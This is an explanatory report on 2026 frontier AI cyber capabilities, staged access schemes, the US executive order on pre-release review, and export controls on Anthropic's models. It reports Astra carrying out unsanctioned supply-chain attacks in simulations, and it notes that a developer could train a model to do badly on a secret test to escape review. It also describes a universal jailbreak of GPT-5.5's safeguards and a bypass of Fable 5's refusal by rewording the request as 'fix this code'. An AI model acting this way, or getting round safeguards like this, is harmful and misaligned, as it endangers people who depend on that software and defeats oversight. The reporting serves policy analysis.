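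General models can now do this without special preparation. In Opus 5's system card, the safety report published with the model in July, Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically for cyber work and rates it substantially behind Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, at exploiting flaws. Yet Opus 5 scored 8 out of 10 on "The Last Ones", according to onyxdigital's blog post *It was in the system card*, which quotes AISI's findings from that document. That score is comparable to those of the Mythos models, so the range is now too easy to tell strong models apart.

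Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. By late October, AISI had not published a general cyber score for either model. Its main published result on Astra, from 28 September, is that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

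The evidence on raw ability comes from the developers and a firm that works with them. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top cyber level in its own risk rules. A model reaches that level if it can, with no human help, produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It released the model four weeks later, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to be rated "Critical".

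Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation, used real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model met 86 of 226 objectives, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a browser component and an up-to-date phone, which Irregular is reporting to those responsible for the products. Neither model met any objective in the hardest class, and Astra was no better than its predecessor at evasion, succeeding in about half of those tasks. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so by "well-protected" OpenAI must mean something less than the best protection available.

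Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber results of any model the company had released, and that it matched or beat Mythos 5 in all its tests.

### Do attackers gain more than defenders?

Attackers were already fast before any of these models appeared. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported in March 2026 that across the flaws it studied, the first attack came an average of seven days before the patch. VulnCheck's 80-day median is not comparable, because the two firms start counting from different events and Mandiant's figure is an average, which a few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for months can pull to before the patch date. Neither figure measures the effect of Mythos, and Mandiant's predates the model's release.

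A head start with a strong model helps defenders most against attacks that come before the patch, because the software maker can find the flaw first. It helps much less after the patch is released, while users are still testing and installing it.

The argument that attackers gain more rests on the period after the patch. An attacker needs only one flaw that works and does not care what else breaks. Mythos improved most at writing exploits, which used to require rare skill. Restricted access also delays attackers only briefly. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise placed its cyber ability level with that of Opus 4.6, released in February. Kimi K3, released in July, a hundred days after the Mythos announcement,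 completed AISI's company network once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It was much weaker at exploits, gaining full control in none of the 41 ExploitBench cases.

Defenders had the strongest models before attackers did, they can search their own code without hiding, and one good fix protects everyone who installs it. While testing Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times the number it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic product built on its public models, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These organisations were repairing their own code and had staff to do it. The slow repair figures on Anthropic's dashboard come from volunteers repairing code that others depend on.

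So far, the number of flaws that attackers are known to use has risen much less than the number found, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Defenders probably gain more where one organisation owns the code and can push updates to its users, as browser makers do. Attackers probably gain more in the cases national cyber centres mostly deal with, where volunteers write the fixes and the users who must install them, such as hospitals, cannot switch off their machines.

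### A second way to stage access

Anthropic gave defenders time by withholding a whole model. OpenAI instead sorts users through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Everyone may use the general model, which has safeguards that refuse dangerous security requests, and those who show they do legitimate defensive work get fewer refusals. OpenAI's Daybreak programme applies the same idea to Astra. According to Mathrubhumi, vetted security teams and infrastructure maintainers get a less restricted version for checking whether flaws are real, analysing malware and building tools to detect attacks.

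The OpenAI approach reaches far more defenders, but it depends on the safeguards working. AISI tested them on GPT-5.5, whose abilities were close to those of Mythos. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its score on expert exercises as 71.4 percent, against 68.6 for Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then strengthened the system, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration fault. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on general sale throughout and no cyber catastrophe followed. That is mild reassurance at best, since evidence of attacks often takes months to surface.

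Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's method. In May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models like Mythos. By September it was selling the same underlying model in two forms: Fable 5.1 for the public, with safeguards that block risky cyber work, and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. It admitted that the public version would sometimes refuse harmless requests. On 6 October it replaced the separate Glasswing arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals and moved existing Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier.

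Under both schemes, a private company decides who counts as a defender. Foreign utilities and cyber centres needed approval from Anthropic or OpenAI even before a US order in June limited foreign access to Anthropic's models.

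## June 2026: the US executive order on early government access to models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which creates a way for US security agencies to examine a powerful AI model before its developer gives it to outside users. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had decided on their own which defenders got a new model first. The order gives the government a say in that decision if the company agrees. It could hardly require companies to take part, because an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself create new duties for private firms.

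The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), fills three pages of the Federal Register, and about half of it concerns ordinary cyber defence. Trump gave agencies 30 days to prioritise the defence of military and civilian federal systems. He told CISA to issue binding directives, which it did with its June directive on patching, and told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. CISA also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest models "where appropriate". He also told officials to look for grant money for AI flaw-finding and widen a hiring scheme for security specialists, and told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* points out that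 the order leaves open whether small organisations could staff and run such tools, and that it adds no protections for privacy or consumers.

### How a model goes through the process

Section 3 of the order sets out the access scheme. It begins when a developer voluntarily asks the government whether its unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model".

Officials then measure the model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark. The order covers models that reach a threshold score, which is also secret. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would not be covered.

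The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and the protection of trade secrets. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

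| Who | Part in the process |
|---|---|
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Write the benchmark and the access rules |
| National cyber director, the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department through NIST | Advise on both |
| Director of the NSA | Decides whether a model is covered |
| National cyber director, science adviser and director of CISA | Advise the NSA director on that decision |
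| Developer | Volunteers the model, gives access, helps choose partners |

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners. The order does not set how long the partners have access before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month. News reports, including those of the German broadcaster DW, often describe the 30 days instead as a delay before public release.

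The NSA's role is also delicate because it both hacks foreign targets and defends American military systems. It therefore has its own uses for a model that finds flaws. The order leaves limits on how agencies may use a model to the access rules.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The legal journal Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. But the disclaimer applies only to this section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those laws, on export controls, against Anthropic's newest models.

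### From 90 days to 30

The administration considered several stricter proposals before settling on this text. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans by early May, and that some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them. The White House cyber office was also working on a rule requiring the Pentagon to test models before federal, state or local governments used them, but the order does not include it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early unsigned draft would have made review compulsory.

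By 19 May the plan was voluntary. That day the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber policy office, explained it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), citing a report in The Information, said Trump might sign the order on 21 May.

He put it off, saying he did not want to do anything that could hold back America's lead over China. The accounting firm EY attributes the delay to worries among White House officials and industry about innovation. Politico published the draft the next day, and the June order is nearly identical to it, as Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

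*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, highlights two differences between the May draft and the signed order. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, and the signed order allows 30. The signed order also added the Commerce Department to those who must be consulted in designing the scheme. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls the 30 days a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

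AISI estimates that the cyber abilities of AI models double every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length of task that the best models can finish grows by about 16 percent in 30 days and by more than half in 90. A developer held back for three months could therefore release a model that its rivals had already passed.

The compromise left defenders worse off. Thirty days is enough to measure a model and perhaps to see which systems it threatens, but Anthropic gives software maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw, and many need longer. The trusted partners would therefore do most of the repair work, in the stage whose length the order does not set.

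### CAISI's agreements

A civilian route to early testing already existed. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that CAISI, its model-testing body, had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), the agreements provide for evaluations of frontier models before release. CAISI's predecessor had signed similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, so by May 2026 five large American developers had accepted some form of early testing.

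EY presents the order as formalising what these companies had already agreed to do. That is fair in principle, but the order gives the NSA director the important decision of whether a particular model is covered. It does not name CAISI. NIST, which houses CAISI, advises on the design of the benchmark and the access rules, but is not among the officials the NSA director must consult about a particular model. The government's most experienced model testers could therefore hold records on a model but have no formal say in whether it is covered.

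The two routes can still operate at the same time. CAISI leads unclassified tests and looks at biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking, while the new process is classified and covers only hacking. CAISI also publishes some of its findings, as it did with its tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but the order does not require any agency to publish anything about the models it reviews.

CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued joint guidance on 16 October about incidents caused by AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. CAISI did so as CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its name since a September order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language.

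### The first models, and the unpublished framework

The government first used its new influence in late June, before the process existed, when the White House's cyber policy and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

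OpenAI complied and launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on 26 June. It said it had told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had wanted a general launch. teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6* quotes him as saying that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he did not "like the idea of the government picking the customers." By 8 July the administration had cleared a wider release, which soon followed.

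The 60-day deadline for the access rules, which officials call the framework, fell on 1 August. Two days later, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that a White House official had said the administration met the deadline, but had not described the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so many observers expected to read the framework. The official told Axios, for *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that the rules being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

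Outsiders know about the framework from people whom officials briefed at a White House meeting on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as one that is closed (the developer does not let others download it), has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks, but it does not clearly define those abilities or risks. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on access and detailed logs of who uses it. Several offices take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release rather than early versions.

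The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions*. Conner's questions included which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Only one model, GPT-6 Astra, is publicly known to have gone through the finished process. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed it and called the review productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Officials have not published a list of the models they reviewed or any results.

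Reports suggest that the government also tested, or meant to test, several other models in the autumn. In September the national cyber director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AISI until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, drawing on Politico, quotes a senior official calling this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published.

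One example of this cooperation came on 2 December, when the national cyber director's office, the NSA and CISA said that American developers had recently disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat, as The Paypers reported in *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Governments wanted this sort of warning after Mythos, although the agencies credited the developers' own disclosures and not a pre-release review.

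### Secret thresholds and unnamed partners

Some secrecy makes sense because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape review. Foreign intelligence services would also learn from a published threshold which skills worry the NSA.

Some of the disadvantages fall on companies that were not briefed. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry worries that these companies will not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' fear that officials may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Outsiders cannot check whether the NSA applies the same threshold to rival companies.

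A secret threshold can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Within months, AISI's hardest exercises no longer distinguished between the best models. If the NSA kept its threshold at the level of Mythos Preview, most strong new models would soon be above it. If the threshold moved with the state of the art, as the reported definition suggests, a model as capable as the ones that alarmed officials in April 2026 might go unreviewed in 2027 because better ones existed.

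Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a larger and deliberate gap. The order does not mention them, but the framework exempts them and disclaims any restriction on them after release. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that on the day of the August briefing, officials told companies they were considering adding these models. No developer can recall such a model once people have copies. Even if open-weight models were added, Chinese developers would have little reason to volunteer. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). GLM-5.2 is only months behind the best closed models by AISI's measure, so a review of American closed models gives defenders a few extra months at most.

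The order also gives little detail on trusted partners. It states their purpose, which is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but sets no criteria for choosing them. Early access has commercial as well as defensive value for a bank or a security firm. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a paper from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes a hypothetical case in which the government secretly approves one political party's national committee as a partner before an election and leaves out the other's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. The one documented case of partner selection is GPT-5.6, and accounts differ on whether the government approved the partners or only knew who they were.

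American allies could not tell whether they counted as partners. Axios asked the EU, which declined to comment, and Britain, which did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The September request gave a partial answer, as Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only US organisations had access, although AISI had tested Astra before its release. A British cyber centre can therefore expect to see an American model after Washington does, if at all.

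### Should review be compulsory?

The order contains no penalty for a company that refuses. Critics who want stronger rules see this as its main defect. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told Roll Call (*Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026) that Congress should pass his bill, which would "make that sort of reporting and monitoring mandatory". The bill would set up a programme of compulsory reviews in the Energy Department. In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, called for a law that "makes federal government review of advanced AI models mandatory".

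Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, again made the case for mandatory AI reviews on 17 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* quotes him on the need to "make sure we're actually looking at these models before they're deployed". He also argued that private testing firms lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The administration had by then moved towards what Trump called "self-policing", with an accord that six AI companies signed in September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

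The case against the order starts from its own preamble, in which Trump promises to "refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Other critics worry more about how officials will use their power than about the regulatory burden. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, warned that government involvement in choosing partners risked "potential weaponization" against any company at odds with the administration. In a recent example of such a conflict, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk shortly before Mythos appeared, and Anthropic had sued. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than Biden's rules.

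Critics on the left use nearly the same words. The Center for American Progress paper, also by Conner, argues that no company can treat the process as voluntary after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market and then asked OpenAI to hold one back. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from a technology think tank, makes the same argument from those two events. The timing supports them, since two weeks after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI accepted limits it disliked. But OpenAI had agreed to government testing in 2024, when nobody was threatening it, and a source told Axios that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", so ordinary commercial caution would explain much of what OpenAI did.

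The critics disagree more about what should restrain the people who run the testing than about testing itself. A statute could answer some of Londoño's and Thierer's objections by making the criteria public and letting companies go to court. It would also give officials the formal power to say no, which they now lack. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order has already created the hardest part of a compulsory system, a government benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous.

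The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA each covered model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. A company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

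The order does not require developers to wait before releasing a model. But if officials press a developer to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6, the order sets no deadline that the developer could hold them to, and its closing clause rules out any right that a company could enforce in court.

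## June 2026: foreign governments lose access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving foreign nationals its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, without a government licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The controls ended after 18 days, but foreign cyber agencies did not automatically regain access to Mythos.

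### What the order covered

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. As with the 5.1 versions released in September, Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, available to a small number of vetted Glasswing partners. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The order defined a foreign national as any person who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation not incorporated there. It therefore covered a British ministry, as well as any engineer at Anthropic's own offices who met this definition. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report on the letter carried by News Times.

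| From | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Vetted Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | US organisations on an approved list | No customers |
| 1 July | US organisations; talks continuing on other partners | The public, worldwide |

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the 26 June list of organisations approved to use Mythos 5 had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on it. Their foreign employees could use the model too, as could Anthropic's. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls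 on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026).

The return to the status quo that Bove describes applied to the public but not to foreign defenders. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners, domestic and international. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the first organisations to get the model back were all American.

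### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

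The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, so it was an odd fit for an order that covered the whole world, including America's closest allies. It was also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A user of Fable 5 receives answers, but not the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the controls, which implies that the department did not yet have that power.

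The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the US exempt compiled programs, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from a compiled program to its source code.

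Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). If the department's reading of the law is right, a similar letter could stop foreigners using any American cloud service that finds software flaws.

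### Two accounts of the motive

The official reason, given in Lutnick's letter, was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report. The immediate trigger was a way past Fable 5's safeguards that researchers at Amazon had found. Amazon raised the matter with the government, and the administration says Anthropic did not take it seriously. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw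 Fable voluntarily.

Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request, described the test in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5 to review it all for security issues. When Fable 5 refused, they asked it to "fix this code". Anthropic says the model then identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

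Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic is a party to the dispute, and Moussouris signed an open letter against the controls. But anyone with the paper can easily check the claim, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

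The other account is that the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing to give it unlimited use of the company's models. The Pentagon had applied its supply-chain label after Anthropic refused to let the military use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In the CNN report *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, Gold (2026) calls the June order the latest in a series of hostile actions against the company. A source also told CNN that during early talks on the June executive order, before Fable 5 was on the market, officials had discussed barring foreign nationals from working on such models.

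The evidence for this second account is circumstantial. Anthropic had every reason to make the accusation but called the order a misunderstanding. The Amazon report fits the timing and the way the dispute ended, with a new filter.

The flaw in Fable's safeguards does not explain the whole order. Vetted foreign partners had received Mythos 5 because it had fewer safeguards, so the flaw was no reason to cut them off. Fear that the model might reach hostile intelligence services could explain it, but Lutnick applied the order to allies and rivals alike. Besides a filter, the government came out of the dispute with Anthropic's promise of expanded early access to its most capable models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing.

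### India and Britain

Business Standard names four Indian bodies that lost access to Mythos and other recent Anthropic models only weeks after receiving them: CERT-In, the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, the telecoms department's Digital Intelligence Platform, and the centre that protects critical infrastructure. These four are most of the bodies responsible for India's cyber defence. Teams at some Indian IT companies also lost access.

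The government then approached the handful of Indian companies that still had Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, and encouraged them to share their results with the rest of the industry. By then, officials were also planning a national command centre for AI threats.

Downing Street lobbied for a British exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source gave this "zero chance", and that American officials expected any easing to apply to all countries. Britain's testers had lost less than India's agencies, because AISI had examined both models before their release. A minister told the House of Lords about these tests on 16 June, according to a transcript on the website Westminster Brief, but could say only that the government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation.

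AISI's interruption came in September, for a different reason. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and the White House asked for American tests to come first. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

It is hard to establish how much testing stopped. AISI had still received Astra, and ministers never confirmed any wider loss, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine reported that testing had resumed, but Narayan said Britain had worked with the US government and the developers to "retain" early access, as quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve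 us*. He did not list all the models, so the announcement does not show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

### Does a cyber centre need the strongest model?

The argument for access is that a government can use today's best models to find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers get models as good. Narayan said that frontier AI had helped find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities in two British pilots. He did not name the models, so the pilots are evidence that capable AI helps but not that the newest model is necessary. Mozilla's experience is better evidence that the choice of model matters, because its team used two models on the same browser and fixed far more flaws with the stronger one, though the amount of searching may also have differed.

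NCSC New Zealand took the opposite view eight days before the order. Its *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026), adapted from Australian advice, tells officials that government bodies "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected." It advises these bodies to patch promptly, require more than a password to log in, give each user as little access as the job allows, watch for unusual behaviour, and be able to restore their data. Each body should also make a named executive accountable for the risk.

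British experience supports much of this. The NCSC blames most successful attacks on the familiar weaknesses that these measures address, and the British minister told the Lords that many basic precautions would reduce the threat from the new models. Narayan credited a central monitoring service with the most striking improvement he reported, a cut from 50 days to eight in the time government takes to fix a weakness.

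Mandiant found that the first attack on a flaw often comes before a patch exists, so prompt patching cannot prevent it. The limited user access and good backups that New Zealand advises still reduce the damage, but the agency still depends on somebody else to find the flaw.

The advice makes most sense for its audience, agencies that mostly run software other people wrote. A national centre has other jobs, such as warning the country what a new model can do, which requires access to that model rather than an older one. If the centre searches for flaws in government systems, a model some months old may be enough to find the easier ones, as Anthropic's repeat of the Amazon test suggests. The strongest models matter more on hard targets, as Irregular's tests of Astra against real products showed.

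### Ways to secure access

Governments that want a strong model have four main ways to get one.

Governments can seek an agreement with Washington, which cut off access in June. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends such guarantees between governments in place of commercial contracts. Britain's experience gives an idea of the effort involved. It spent weeks on diplomacy, including a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King, to keep access that its institute already had under voluntary agreements. Asked how long the result would last, Narayan said that when a country relies on "someone else's technology" it must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports. An ally that accepts such an agreement may also have to wait behind American agencies for access.

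Agreements with developers are quicker and require less of a government, but Washington can override them in an afternoon. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported in July that Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of cyber partners would need explicit approval from the US government, though a White House official said participation was voluntary. Access can also come late. The EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of talks to begin testing Mythos 5, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In the same article, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex says an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". He wants compulsory testing, but a British law could not compel an American company to break an American export order.

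Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that an agency has already downloaded, but attackers can download it too. The agency must supply its own computers and specialists, and judging by AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, its model will be some months behind the best closed ones. Both models are Chinese, and many governments would hesitate to run a Chinese model on sensitive code. In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, ruled out relying on one.

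He proposed instead that the institute lead the training of a British model, for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A model built at that price would probably be weaker than the open-weight ones, so Britain would gain control but not greater capability. The government's £1.6 billion for "sovereign AI" is mostly for other things. Some £1.1 billion is for AI hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chip, and £500 million is for investment in British AI firms. Ministers hope to make Britain the supplier of something other countries cannot do without. That may one day strengthen its bargaining position, but it would not give the NCSC a substitute for Mythos if Washington issued another order like June's. The Surrey paper recommends the cheaper step of including the loss of frontier AI in the national risk register and in procurement terms, so that agencies plan for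 it.

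## India's plan for a unified command centre

On 25 June 2026, Business Standard reported that the Indian government was planning a single command centre for the threats that frontier models pose to cybersecurity. The United States had cut India's cyber agencies off from Mythos thirteen days earlier. The article remains the main evidence that the plan exists. By early December the government had not announced the centre, and the law that would give it powers had not reached the consultation paper stage.

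### What the officials described

The article relies on unnamed officials. They expected the centre to work under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which also runs CERT-In. The centre would lead the government's policy on AI threats, coordinate the preparations of central and state departments, and make sure they adopted protective measures by set dates. Its members would probably come from government, universities and the companies that build frontier models. Its authority would come from an AI law that the ministry was drafting. The ministry did not answer the newspaper's email.

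One official justified the plan by saying they expected the time available to react to an attack to shrink drastically within months. Aryan (2026) calls the proposed centre "empowered and unified" in *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats*, a reprint of the same article. The officials did not say who would lead it, whether it could give orders to companies, or whether it would absorb any existing body.

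The deadlines would be the biggest change. Unlike CISA, an Indian centre would also set them for state governments. That would be hard to do well, because the states run very different systems. Bhattacharjee (2026) reports in *NIC's fragmented IT architecture raises questions over cyber resilience* that state-level teams at the National Informatics Centre (NIC), the government's in-house technology provider, choose their own databases and monitoring tools, and that hardly any state uses the NIC's application for secret Cabinet papers in real time. A single patching deadline would therefore take much more work to meet in some states than in others.

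Seats for AI companies would also be useful, because an official who already knows whom to ask for a developer's logs can save hours.

### The law that has not arrived

On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Until then the government had maintained that the existing Information Technology Act and its rules could deal with AI's harms, Hindustan Times reported in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. Vaishnaw said the paper would cover cybersecurity as well as AI's wider benefits and harms, according to Financial Express.

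By November, ministry officials were leaning away from a single set of rules. An official quoted in Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach* worried that strict rules from the IT ministry would affect every industry, and preferred to let the regulators of sectors such as banking go ahead, as the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) and the securities regulator SEBI had already done. The ministry also planned to ask in its consultation paper who should regulate AI.

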